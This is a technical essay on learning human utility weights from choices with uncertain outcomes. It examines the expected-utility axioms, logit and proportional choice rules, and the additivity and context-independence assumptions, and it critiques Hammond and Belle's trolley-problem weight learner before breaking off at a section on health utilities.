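# Learning human utility weights from choices with uncertain outcomes, and when linear, context-free utility is a plausible assumption

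## How choices are turned into utility weights, and what the two assumptions say

Preference elicitation means working out how much people value things from the choices they make. Economists use it to measure attitudes to financial risk, and health economists use it to compare how bad different illnesses are. More recently, AI developers have used it to give machines goals that resemble those of their users. The method takes a record of choices, usually between two options at a time, and assigns a number, called a utility weight, to each good or bad thing that a choice can bring about.

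Most choices worth studying have uncertain results. A patient who agrees to an operation gets a chance of recovery and a chance of something worse, and her consent reflects both how much she wants to recover and how likely she thinks recovery is. Decision theory can separate these two factors, but the general method needs far more data than anyone can collect. Two assumptions make it practical. The first is that the total value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its parts, so saving two people is worth the value of saving one plus the value of saving the other. The second is that the weights stay the same from one situation to the next.

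Neither assumption is obviously true of people. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) describes a system that learns moral judgements from records of decisions. Its software lets the user choose whether utility is linear in the outcome variables and, separately, whether it may vary with context. Choosing sensibly is difficult, partly because "linear" and "context-free" each cover several different claims.

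### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome variable is one feature of how things turn out, such as whether a patient survives or how much money a household has left. The simplest kind takes the value 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. A full outcome is a list of values, one for each variable, and a utility function assigns a number to every list. An option with an uncertain result is a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, note that these probabilities may be a person's own estimates as well as known odds. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

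The classic way to measure utilities is to have people choose between certain outcomes and lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) describes the general method, which decision analysts call the standard gamble. The best outcome is set to 1 and the worst to 0, and the utility of any outcome in between is the probability of the best outcome at which the person is indifferent between the lottery and having that outcome for certain.

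The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way up, and the new numbers describe the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree.

All this presupposes that people value lotteries by their expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what that takes. Their theorem starts from preferences alone and imposes four conditions on them:

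- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: for any option ranked between two others, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good. This guarantees that the standard gamble has an answer.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, then mixing each of them with the same chance of some third thing leaves the ranking as it was.

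A person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as she does. That function is unique except for the choice of its zero point and unit.

Independence is the axiom that makes value linear in probabilities, and the holidays show how. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. By Independence she stays indifferent when one replaces the other inside a larger lottery. Take, then, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Swap Bangkok for its equivalent and the whole thing becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam, which has a utility of 3/8, exactly half of Bangkok's 3/4. Every lottery boils down in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the sum of the probabilities times the utilities. (People break the axiom in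 some well-known choices between money gambles.)

The theorem leaves two gaps that cause problems later. First, it doesn't restrict how the utilities of different outcomes relate to each other. Having both of two goods may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate utilities, and the four axioms hold either way. Second, it provides no way to compare utilities between people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two travellers may share the same ranking and the same 3/4 even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it the least bad option. A survey that pools thousands of answers into one set of weights therefore adds its own assumption about how people's utilities compare.

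### From wavering choices to weights

The traveller in the theorem has exact preferences, but real people offered the same pair of gambles twice make the same choice only about 75–85% of the time on average, according to measurements that Chen and Liu (2026) cite in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*. Any method meant for real data therefore needs a choice rule, which links the utilities of the options to the probability that a person picks each one.

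The usual rule follows from a simple model of error. Each time someone considers an option, her impression of it equals its expected utility plus a random disturbance, and she takes whichever option makes the better impression. Chen and Liu let the disturbances be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, and work through the integral. The result is the logit rule:

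P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[EU(X) − EU(Y)]))

Here EU is expected utility and β is the sensitivity, the inverse of the spread of the disturbances. At β = 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1, so *High-Dimensional Linear Preference Model* includes error-free choice as a special case.

For example, a gamble might give A with probability p and nothing otherwise, while the alternative gives B for certain. Setting the utility of nothing to 0 and of A to 1 fixes the scale's zero and unit. The gamble then has utility p, and B has an unknown utility w. If people split evenly between the two at p = 0.5, the options have equal utility, so w = 0.5. If 70% take the gamble when p is 0.8, its utility exceeds B's by 0.3, and the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing it is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Dividing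 0.85 by 0.3 gives a sensitivity of about 2.8.

The first two observations determine the two unknowns, so testing the model requires a third. With w = 0.5 and β = 2.8, the logit rule predicts that 30% will take the gamble at p = 0.2. If only 10% do, no pair of values reproduces all three percentages. Researchers typically then use maximum likelihood. They choose the weight and sensitivity that make the full set of observed choices most probable, and check how far the predictions still differ from the data.

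*Can differences in individual learning explain patterns of technology adoption*, a study of hybrid rice in Bihar, India, used a choice of this kind. Participants could take 20 rupees for certain or a draw that paid 40 for a blue bead and 10 for a green one. The study modeled their choices with a logit rule on the difference in expected utility, using each participant's own beliefs about the beads as the probabilities. The researchers took the shape of the utility function from separate risk experiments, so only the beliefs had to be learned from these choices. This was prudent because someone who turns down the draw may dislike risk or may think blue beads are rare, and the refusal alone does not show which.

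The 70% in the example could mean that one person takes the gamble seven times in ten, or that seventy out of a hundred people take it. Chen and Liu develop their model for a single person and note that it can be extended to a population, with the utilities representing a shared consensus and the disturbances representing differences between individuals. The formula is the same, but for a population the "noise" includes real disagreement about values, and the single weight for B may not match any one person's.

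Hammond and Belle use a different link. They assume that the probability of a decision is proportional to its expected utility, which for two options means:

P(X over Y) = EU(X) / (EU(X) + EU(Y))

*Stochastic representation decision theory* arrives at a rule of this form from the mathematics of random walks, though with a more elaborate utility inside it, and *Stochastic representation decision theory* identifies it as the ratio version of a choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. With B at 0.5, the two rules agree on an even split and then drift apart:

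| Chance of A in the gamble | Share taking the gamble, logit rule (β = 2.8) | Share taking the gamble, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 62% |
| 1 | 80% | 67% |

The rules also respond differently when a constant is added to every utility or every utility is multiplied by a constant. If we add 1 to every utility, getting nothing is worth 1, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1.5. At p = 0.8 the gamble is then worth 1.8 and B is worth 1.5. The difference is still 0.3, so the logit rule still gives 70%, but the proportional rule gives 1.8/3.3, or about 55%, down from 62%. If we instead multiply the original utilities by ten, the proportional rule still gives 62%, but the logit rule rises to almost 100% unless the sensitivity is divided by ten.

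The theorem leaves the zero of the utility scale arbitrary, and the logit rule is consistent with this because its predictions depend only on differences in utility. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes that researchers can therefore estimate only differences from health surveys. Under the proportional rule, someone has to decide which outcome has zero utility, and the predictions depend on that choice. The rule also fails when expected utilities are negative, which is why Hammond and Belle require every contribution to be zero or more. Zeros cause problems too, and Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* describes a growing literature that tries to modify Luce's classical model to allow for options that nobody ever chooses, which occur in almost all real data.

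The proportional rule and the logit rule do not return the same weights. Under the proportional rule, the 70% at p = 0.8 gives B = 0.34, but the even split at p = 0.5 gives B = 0.5, so data that fit the logit rule perfectly contradict the proportional one. Hammond and Belle regard the exact form of their proportional rule as harmless. They argue that it simplifies the calculations and expresses little more than the principle that people are more likely to choose what has higher expected utility, but the logit rule satisfies that principle as well. The logit rule also deserves some suspicion. Cavagnaro and a co-author complain that researchers who theorize about utility in great detail then adopt a ready-made logit or similar rule, with little or no discussion of why choices should vary in that way.

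Chen and Liu observe that even when the logit rule is right, choices alone cannot separate the scale of the utilities from the sensitivity, because doubling every utility and halving the sensitivity gives the same choice probabilities. Fixing A at 1 removed this ambiguity in the example, but it returns when someone compares weights across groups or settings.

### Linear in what?

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so doubling the chance of outcome A doubles what A adds to the gamble's value. This is an assumption about how people treat uncertainty, not about what the outcomes contain.

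Under additive utility, the utility of an outcome is the sum of separate contributions, one from each outcome variable. If the variables take only the values 0 and 1, this is the sum of the weights of the variables that equal 1. *Maximizing Utility or Avoiding Losses*, a paper on how people choose neighbourhoods, notes that with a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one attribute can make up for any loss on another. A person who would not accept a dangerous street in exchange for any amount of extra floor space therefore does not have additive utility with finite weights.

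The word "independence" is used for both assumptions, which can be confusing. The Independence axiom concerns prizes that exclude each other, as when a traveller who wins a trip to Cardiff does not also get one to Amsterdam, while additivity concerns things a person can have together, such as health and wealth. Someone can fully satisfy the axiom and still think health and wealth are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

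Suppose a person assigns a utility of 1 to being healthy and wealthy, 0.6 to health without wealth, 0.2 to wealth without health, and 0 to neither. She can choose between two coin flips. On the first coin, heads brings both goods and tails brings neither. On the second, heads brings health alone and tails brings wealth alone. Each coin gives her a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so an additive utility function would rate them equally, because its expected utility is the weight of health times the chance of health, plus the weight of wealth times the chance of wealth. But her expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for the first coin and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 for the second. The difference comes from the interaction, which is the extra 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2 she gets from having both goods, since only the first coin can bring both, and it does so half the time.

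The general test is called additive independence. A person passes if she is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each variable the same marginal probabilities, meaning the chances of each variable taken on its own, even if the lotteries combine the variables differently. Bacchus and Grove state that preferences pass the test if and only if some additive utility function represents them. The test is practical because nobody has to supply numbers. A researcher can describe the two coins and ask which one the person would rather toss.

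Additivity is easy to confuse with a much weaker property, utility independence. The person in the example wants health whether or not she is wealthy, and wealth whether or not she is healthy, which is what decision analysts mean by utility independence. Bacchus and Grove think people judge this property fairly well, because they only have to judge which things are relevant to which. Yet their own version of the example, with utilities of 5, 2, 1 and 0, has utility independence and fails the test with the coins. Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, shows that changing the 5 to a 3 makes the function additive. When people agree that health matters regardless of wealth, they give only the direction of the preference, but additivity also requires its size to stay the same.

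"Linear" has another meaning, common in statistics and machine learning. A utility function is linear in features if it is a weighted sum of chosen features, which may themselves be complicated functions of the outcome. The utility function in the health and wealth example is not additive, but it is linear in three features: health with a weight of 0.6, wealth with 0.2, and "both at once" with 0.2. Shoham notes that any utility function can be rewritten as a weighted sum over suitably chosen factors, though the number of factors needed ranges from about the logarithm of the number of possible states to roughly the number of states. So a claim that human values are linear in features has no content until someone specifies the features.

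Utility can also be additive without being linear, so evidence for one of these properties does not establish the others. If someone values money with diminishing returns and adds that value to the value of her health, her utility is additive across the two variables but not linear in dollars. Someone who overweights small probabilities but sums the values of each outcome's parts has additive utility, but her preferences are not linear in probabilities.

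### Which context?

Circumstance-independence means that the weights are the same whatever the background situation. The statistician Leonard Savage included a version of it in his 1954 theory of choice. Under his axiom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls State Neutrality, learning which state of the world is actual does not change the ranking of outcomes. Savage needed the axiom because he inferred people's beliefs from the bets they chose. If a person values a prize more when it rains, she may choose a bet that pays the prize in rain for that reason, and not because she thinks rain is likely.

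This assumption is closely related to additivity. Suppose the person with utilities of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 cannot choose her wealth. Health then adds 0.6 when she is poor and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 when she is wealthy. The 0.2 difference in the weight on health is the same interaction that made her utility non-additive. We can describe her as having non-additive utility if her choice affects her wealth, or context-dependent weights if her wealth is already given.

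An analyst can therefore often replace a failure of one assumption with a failure of the other. Bacchus and Grove study conditional additive independence, where two sets of variables are additive once a third set is held at some fixed value, though their contributions may change when that value changes. Hammond and Belle's software has this structure when "linear" is on and "context-free" is off: utility is a weighted sum within each context, and each context has its own weights. This requires more weights, and it can also leave outcomes in different contexts impossible to compare. If nobody ever chooses the context, the data contain no choices between an outcome in one context and an outcome in another, so the analyst cannot learn from them whether being wealthy and ill is better than being poor and well.

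Menu-independence means that the value of an option does not depend on which other options are on offer. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others have argued that it can reasonably fail. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speed stands out when a buyer compares cars A and B, safety when she compares B and C, and beauty when she compares A and C, so she may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. John Broome, another philosopher, replies that the value of a fully described option cannot depend on the alternatives. If the comparison changes how the buyer sees the car, the option's description should include that change. Otherwise, her preferences should be transitive.

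Broome's reply is strong as a point about rationality, but it is little help to anyone fitting weights to data. Each time the analyst preserves the assumption by adding "when the alternative was a faster car" to an outcome, the list of outcomes grows, and what the analyst learned about the old outcome no longer applies to the new one. If the analyst describes outcomes finely enough, every choice becomes consistent with context-free utility, but the assumption then predicts nothing about the next choice.

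Presentation-independence means that the weights do not depend on when or how someone asks about them. A standard gamble, in which people name the probability that makes them indifferent, should give B the same weight as a series of yes-or-no offers. Rewording a question without changing its facts should not change the answer. This is perhaps the least demanding of the assumptions philosophically, since hardly anyone argues that wording should affect what people value. A person can satisfy it and still value health more when wealthy, or can have the same weights in every circumstance and still answer differently when a question is reworded.

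All of these are hard to check because people answer inconsistently. Chen and Liu list two common explanations for someone giving two different answers to what looks like the same question: her utility depends on some state that has changed, or she made an error in responding. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right if they ask each person only once. If they repeat the question under fixed conditions, the variation in her answers measures error. A systematic shift when conditions change is then evidence about the weights.

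However, the fitted values combine utility with sensitivity, so a change in their overall size does not by itself show that people care about things differently. Suppose the fitted values for A and B are 2.8 and 1.4 in a quiet room, and 1.4 and 0.7 under time pressure. The numbers may have halved because people in a hurry make more errors, not because they care half as much about everything. The ratio of B to A is 0.5 in both conditions, and a change in that ratio would be much better evidence that context had altered what people value.

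### What the assumptions buy

With n two-valued outcome variables there are 2^n possible outcomes, and in principle each needs its own utility. Bacchus and Grove subtract two from the count, because the zero and the unit are free, which hardly helps. Additivity cuts the list to n weights. If the weights may vary with context, both figures multiply by the number of contexts:

| Two-valued variables | Additive, one context | Unrestricted, one context | Additive, 50 contexts | Unrestricted, 50 contexts |
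|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 500 | 51,200 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,000 | 52,428,800 |

Fifty contexts is not many, since six yes-or-no facts about the background make 64. Twenty variables is also modest. Braziunas and Boutilier tested their method on a problem with 26, which would mean 67 million outcomes even if each variable had only two values. They describe additive models as by far the most common in practice, although multiplicative and other intermediate forms allow some interactions but not all.

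Additivity simplifies the questions as well as the arithmetic. A researcher can ask about one variable at a time without specifying the others, since they cannot change the answer. Braziunas and Boutilier stress that this matters for the person answering, who may find it unmanageable to compare full outcomes with more than a handful of attributes. They add that a few comparisons of full outcomes remain unavoidable. Questions about pain alone can place moderate pain on a scale from the worst pain to none, and questions about mobility can do the same for mobility, but putting the two on a common scale requires a question that trades pain against mobility.

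Linearity also makes the utilities easier to fit. For each choice, subtract the expected utility of the rejected option from that of the chosen one, and let d be the result times the sensitivity. Under the logit rule, the log-likelihood of the whole record is the sum of −log(1 + e^(−d)) over all the choices. Each d is a weighted sum of the unknown utilities, with known differences in probability as its coefficients, so every term is concave in the utilities, and so is the sum. Any local maximum is therefore a global one, and a search that keeps climbing reaches the best fit. Chen and Liu prove that the task remains a convex program, the technical name for a problem of this kind, even when they estimate a flexible curve for the utility of money and require it to rise and flatten.

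The convexity in their result comes from the logit rule together with linearity in the probabilities and in the unknown weights. It does not require additivity across outcome variables, so a model with a separate weight for "health and wealth together" would be just as easy to optimize, but there would not be enough data to determine its weights. The choices must also differ from one another in enough independent ways. If health and wealth always came together in the options, no number of answers would reveal how much each contributes to utility.

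Chen and Liu show that if a permitted utility function explains every choice, the estimated error shrinks towards zero and the scaled utilities grow until they reach the analyst's upper limit. They also show that if no permitted function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the best fit treats the choices as pure noise. Someone who reads only the fitted weights could mistake the first result for certainty and the second for indifference, when the cause may be a small sample or the wrong family of functions.

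The largest benefit is that the weights apply to cases nobody has been asked about. Twenty weights are enough to value each of a million outcomes, nearly all of which no respondent ever saw, and if circumstance-independence holds, the same values apply in new situations. This makes the method useful for an automated system that will face choices its designers never listed. A false assumption also does its harm in these cases, because there are no answers to check the values against.

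Suppose the person in the health and wealth example is asked only about outcomes with one good or neither. Additive weights of 0.6 for health and 0.2 for wealth fit her answers exactly, but they put the value of having both at 0.8, when for her it is 1. Now suppose the questions cover all four outcomes evenly. The best additive fit by least squares has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with a constant of −0.05, and it misses every outcome by 0.05. Her values and the form of the model are the same in both surveys, but an analyst who compared the weights would see each rise by 0.1 and might well report that her values depend on context.

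## Weights on lives in a trolley survey

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Hammond and Belle turned this into a survey and had their software learn how much the respondents valued each of seven lives. The case is small enough to check by hand, and it explicitly relies on both additivity and circumstance-independence.

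### The survey

One character is on the main track, in the path of the train, and another is on the side track. The six possible characters are one person, five people, 100 people, the respondent's pet, the respondent's best friend and the respondent's family. Any of the six can be on the main track with any of the other five on the side track, which makes 30 contexts. In each one, respondents said which of four things they would do:

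- Do nothing, so that the character on the main track dies.
- Flip a switch, which works with probability 0.6 and sends the train into the character on the side track.
- Push the character on the side track in front of the train, which saves the character on the main track with probability 0.8.
- Jump in front of the train themselves, which certainly saves both characters.

Respondents knew the odds in advance. Hammond and Belle chose these odds because people are generally more averse to pushing someone than to flipping a switch, and a better chance of success might persuade them to push anyway.

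The survey produced 360 records, or twelve for each of its 30 contexts. Each respondent was asked about all 30, so this is about what a dozen people would produce. If half of all people would flip the switch in a given context, an estimate of that share from twelve answers has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

### From answers to weights

The learner starts by fitting a probability model to the records. Each record has 23 yes-or-no variables: twelve for who is on which track, four for the act, and seven for who lives, counting the respondent. The model is a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, a kind of circuit that stores a probability distribution compactly and quickly computes the probability of one thing given another. It also accepts logical rules, which here include that no character is on both tracks and that exactly one of the two characters survives after a push or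 a switch. The rules cut about 8.4 million combinations of the variables to 180, or six for each context. Doing nothing and self-sacrifice account for one each, and the switch and the push for two each because they may work or fail.

From this model the learner reads off how likely people are to choose each act in each context, and how likely each character is to live given the act. Utility is then a weighted sum over survivors. If *a* is the weight on the character on the main track, *b* the weight on the one on the side track and *y* the weight on the respondent, the four acts have these expected utilities:

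| Act | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | b + y |
| Flip the switch | 0.6a + 0.4b + y |
| Push | 0.8a + 0.2b + y |
| Sacrifice oneself | a + b |

The proportional rule links these expected utilities to the probabilities of the acts. With 30 contexts and four acts, that gives 120 equations in seven unknown weights. No set of weights will satisfy them all, so the learner minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights. It also requires every weight to be zero or more. This is non-negative linear regression with L2 regularisation, and it has a single best solution.

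The proportional rule cannot reproduce strong agreement among respondents. The four expected utilities add up to 2.4a + 2.6b + 3y, so the largest share any act can get is a/(2.4a), or 42%, for self-sacrifice when only the character on the main track has any weight. Doing nothing can reach at most 38%, and pushing and switching at most a third each. If eleven of the twelve respondents make the same choice, no non-negative weights will reproduce that result.

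Hammond and Belle (2021), in *Learning tractable probabilistic models for moral responsibility and blame*, loosen the rule by letting the probability of an act be proportional to any suitable increasing function of its expected utility, such as e^x − 1, which is close to the logit rule. The learner applies the inverse of that function to the observed probabilities and then runs the same regression. Their experiments still make probability proportional to expected utility itself. They concede that the learned utilities usually get the order of preferences right but that their sizes depend greatly on the function chosen. This is a serious limitation because the method is supposed to supply those sizes.

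The choices in this survey also don't determine the ratios between weights. Exactly two of the seven lives survive in every possible outcome, so adding the same amount to all seven weights raises the utility of every act equally and leaves every preference between lotteries unchanged. For example, adding 10 to every weight would change weights of 2 on the family and 1 on the pet to 12 and 11. If the learned weight on the family is twice the weight on the pet, that ratio comes from the choice rule and the penalty.

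### Seven weights or more

Hammond and Belle assume that utility is additive because they find it plausible that respondents assigned a weight to each character's life and to their own, and each of those lives has its own outcome variable. They also assume that utility is insensitive to context, because they would not expect the value of a life to depend on which track the character is on, or on whether the character is on a track at all.

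The second reason is a good one for this survey, because the contexts differ only in who stands where, and hardly anyone would say that a best friend is worth less on the main line than on a siding. People may well think that someone on the side track has a stronger claim to be left alone, but that view concerns what one may do to him rather than how much his life is worth. Additivity is also a milder assumption here than it looks, because "five people" and "100 people" are separate characters with their own weights, so 100 lives need not count for twenty times as much as five. Additivity does rule out a respondent valuing her own survival less if it means living on without her family.

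If the weights could differ between contexts there would be 7 × 30 = 210 of them, and without additivity there would be 2^7 = 128 utilities. Most of these would never come into play, because only the two characters on the tracks and the respondent can survive in a given context:

| Model | Parameters on paper | Parameters that affect any choice in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, same in every context | 7 | 7 |
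| Additive, separate weights per context | 210 | 90 |
| Unrestricted, same in every context | 128 | 21 |
| Unrestricted, separate utilities per context | 3,840 | 90 |

The 21 outcomes are the six in which the respondent and one character live and the fifteen in which two characters live and the respondent dies. Testing additivity would have meant comparing a 7-parameter model with a 21-parameter one, which is feasible, but a dozen respondents would have given the test little power. The two entries of 90 match because each context has three possible outcomes and three relevant weights, and three weights can reproduce any three utilities unless doing so requires a negative weight, which is not allowed. Additivity therefore rules out almost nothing when the weights can change with every context.

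### Why the model never prefers the switch

The utility of pushing exceeds that of switching by 0.2(a − b), so pushing is better than switching whenever the character on the main track has the larger weight. If the character on the side track has the larger weight, doing nothing is better than switching by 0.6(b − a) and better than pushing by 0.8(b − a). If the weights are equal, the three acts have the same utility. Switching is therefore never the single best act, whatever the respondent's weights. Self-sacrifice may be better than all three if the respondent puts a low enough weight on her own life.

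This is awkward because Hammond and Belle chose the odds to reflect that people would rather flip a switch than push. Someone who values five strangers above one but flips the switch because she can't bring herself to push is behaving as they expected, yet their utility function can only account for her choice as a mistake.

Relaxing the two assumptions would not help. A switch that works with probability 0.6 gives the same chances of each outcome as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of pushing and a 1/4 chance of doing nothing, because under that lottery the character on the main track survives with probability 3/4 × 0.8 = 0.6. The expected utility of a lottery between two acts lies between the expected utilities of those acts, so switching can never have a higher expected utility than both pushing and doing nothing. This holds for all 3,840 utilities as well as for the seven weights. It also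 holds for any increasing choice function, including the logit rule, because such functions change how often people choose each act but not which act ranks first.

The model has no term for the act itself, although the framework that Hammond and Belle build on allows one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* defines utility over complete descriptions of what happens, including what the agent does, and mentions danger and emotional upheaval as possible downsides of an action. Hammond and Belle restrict utility to the outcome variables for simplicity. They could include the act by adding an eighth variable, equal to 1 when the respondent pushes nobody. Its weight would be positive if people dislike pushing, and utility would still be a weighted sum with the same weights in every context.

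*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger survey, of 70,000 visitors to a website, in which answers depended heavily on how the one person was killed. In every scenario, acting was certain to kill one person and save five. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice when it meant diverting the trolley, 72% when it meant diverting the trolley onto a loop where a person's body would stop it, and 51% when it meant pushing a large man off a footbridge. The order was the same in every country. The respondents were volunteers, and about a third were young men with a college education, so the percentages may not hold for whole populations. But the same people answered all three questions, and a utility function that counts only survivors does not predict the 30-point gap between diverting the trolley and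 pushing the man.

Psychologists who model these choices tend to add a separate term. Cohen and Quinlan (2025), in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, start from a theory similar to Hammond and Belle's. As *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes it, people facing a dilemma try to pick the option with the highest perceived value, as they would in any other choice. But Cohen and Quinlan also use a response bias parameter to account for the difference between pulling a lever and pushing someone. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews a different model, which separates sensitivity to moral norms from a general preference for doing nothing. In studies using that model, the preference for inaction was stronger when researchers asked people what they would do, as Hammond and Belle did, than when they asked what was acceptable.

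Hammond and Belle suggest that many people accept the switch and reject the push because pushing breaks a rule against killing. They see an advantage in software that can combine logical rules with learned utilities, but the rules they used in this experiment only describe who can be where and who can survive.

### Do the learned weights match anything?

Hammond and Belle report two successes, one of which is that in all 30 contexts, the act to which their model assigns the highest probability is the one that most respondents chose. This result supports the probability model, which learns how often people choose each act directly from the records, without using utilities. The result would be the same whatever the utility weights were, so it doesn't test them.

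The second result does concern the weights. Hammond and Belle had no independent measure of how much respondents valued each life, so they compared the learned weights with survival rates, assuming that respondents valued a character more if their choices kept that character alive more often. The two matched closely, and Hammond and Belle concluded that the system had captured the correct utility function with high accuracy. They admit that the comparison favours their model, because the distribution it learns from already includes the survival rates.

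The problem is worse than that. For each character, let *s* be the expected number of contexts, out of 30, in which that character survives given the respondents' answers. Every character appears five times on each track and faces each of the others equally often, so the regression treats all six in the same way. Writing out the least-squares conditions for any two characters and subtracting one from the other gives:

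(18.2 + λ)(w₁ − w₂) = s₁ − s₂

The 18.2 depends only on the survival odds set by the design (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), not on anyone's answers. The difference between two characters' weights is therefore a fixed multiple of the difference between their survival totals. If the constraint against negative weights sets some weights to zero, those characters tie and the order of the rest is unaffected. In practice the learner estimates the odds from the records and smooths them, so the relation is approximate. Still, the six weights would have tracked the survival rates even if the respondents had answered at random. Only the respondent's own weight and the overall level could vary much with the answers.

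A survival rate is also a doubtful measure of value, for the same reason that the model cannot represent a preference for the switch. If a respondent never intervenes on principle, each character survives whenever it is on the side track and dies whenever it is on the main track, so all six get the same weight, and she appears to care no more for her family than for her pet. Another respondent flips the switch to save her best friend from the main track, and does nothing when the friend is on the side track. Over those two contexts, the friend's survival total exceeds the other character's by 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. For someone who pushes instead of flipping the switch, the difference is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. The respondent who flips the switch may love her friend just as much, but her reluctance to push makes the friend look a quarter less important. Because every pair appears in both orders, a general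 dislike of acting shrinks the gaps between weights without reversing them. A more specific reluctance, such as refusing to push one's own pet but not a stranger, could also distort the order of the weights.

The other two experiments do have outside measures of utility. One uses 7,446 records from a game in which over 1,000 people assigned tasks to virtual workers. After each of six levels, players described their strategy by ticking boxes, which allowed 32 combinations, and rated their own happiness, which Hammond and Belle took as the utility. If people choose strategies in proportion to expected utility, more popular strategies should make players happier. A plot of popularity against happiness showed no clear positive relation. Hammond and Belle suggest that players may not have played enough rounds to learn what worked, may have misreported their strategies, or may have used strategies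 that made little difference. They conclude that the evidence is not enough to refute their assumption. That is fair, but this was the only one of their three tests that compared human choices with a separate report of how people felt about the results.

In the game, players received ratings from 1 to 5 for timeliness and for quality. Higher ratings should have larger learned weights, but for quality, the top rating had only the third-largest weight. Hammond and Belle noticed that the weights were almost identical to how often each rating occurred, and took this as a sign that the reported strategies had little to do with the results. If every strategy leads to the same mix of ratings, the choices contain no information about which ratings people want. The regression's penalty then selects the smallest weights that fit, which are proportional to the frequencies. These weights can look plausible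 to a user who sees only the output, even though they measure how common each result is.

The remaining experiment uses 100,000 synthetic records of decisions about lung cancer. Hammond and Belle generated them from a published medical decision model in which utility is life expectancy, assuming that doctors follow the model's recommended strategy with some high probability at each step. The learned utility was highest, at 1.000, for the best case, successful chest surgery on a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. It averaged 0.134 for cases in which the patient died. Hammond and Belle expected the learned utilities to match only the order of the true ones, because the simulated doctors did not choose in proportion to expected utility. If a doctor follows the better course nine times in ten whether it adds a month of life or ten years, we can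 infer from her choices which course is better but not by how much.

### From weights to blame

Hammond and Belle want the weights as an input to a measure of blame. In the definition of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the blame for a bad result of act A, compared with an alternative B, starts from how much more likely A made the result. This is then reduced if B would have cost more:

blame = (increase in probability) × (N − extra cost of B) / N

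The extra cost counts as zero if B is no costlier. N sets how much costs matter, and a large N makes them negligible. The overall score is the highest score over all alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, the increase in probability is 1, but the cost of the alternative can bring the blame close to zero. In Hammond and Belle's system, the cost of an act is minus its expected utility, so how much of an excuse someone has depends on the learned weights.

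Suppose the character on the main track has a weight 0.1 higher than the character on the side track, N is 1, and a bystander does nothing. Doing nothing raises the chance of a death on the main track by 0.8 compared with pushing. Pushing has the higher expected utility in the model, so nothing reduces the blame, which is 0.8. If the act of pushing someone to his death itself lowers the bystander's utility by 0.3, the expected utility of pushing is 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 lower than that of doing nothing, and the blame falls to 0.8 × 0.78, or about 0.62. Omitting this loss of utility makes people who refuse to push look more blameworthy than they are by the framework's own standard.

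Errors in the learned probabilities also matter. In one of Hammond and Belle's examples, 100 people are on the main track and there is a 0.6 chance that the respondent's family is on the side track. They report a blame score of 0.554 for the family's death if the respondent flips the switch. The switch works six times in ten, so flipping it can raise the chance of that death by at most 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the blame score cannot exceed that increase. The model had apparently learned quite different odds for this context, from only about twelve answers.

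## Utility weights for states of health

Health economists can check their weights against independent evidence, which Hammond and Belle could not do for their weights on lives. They can ask people about one state of health at a time, fit a scoring function to the answers, and test it on states they left out of the fit. Governments use the resulting weights to decide which treatments to pay for.

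### Gambling with full health and death

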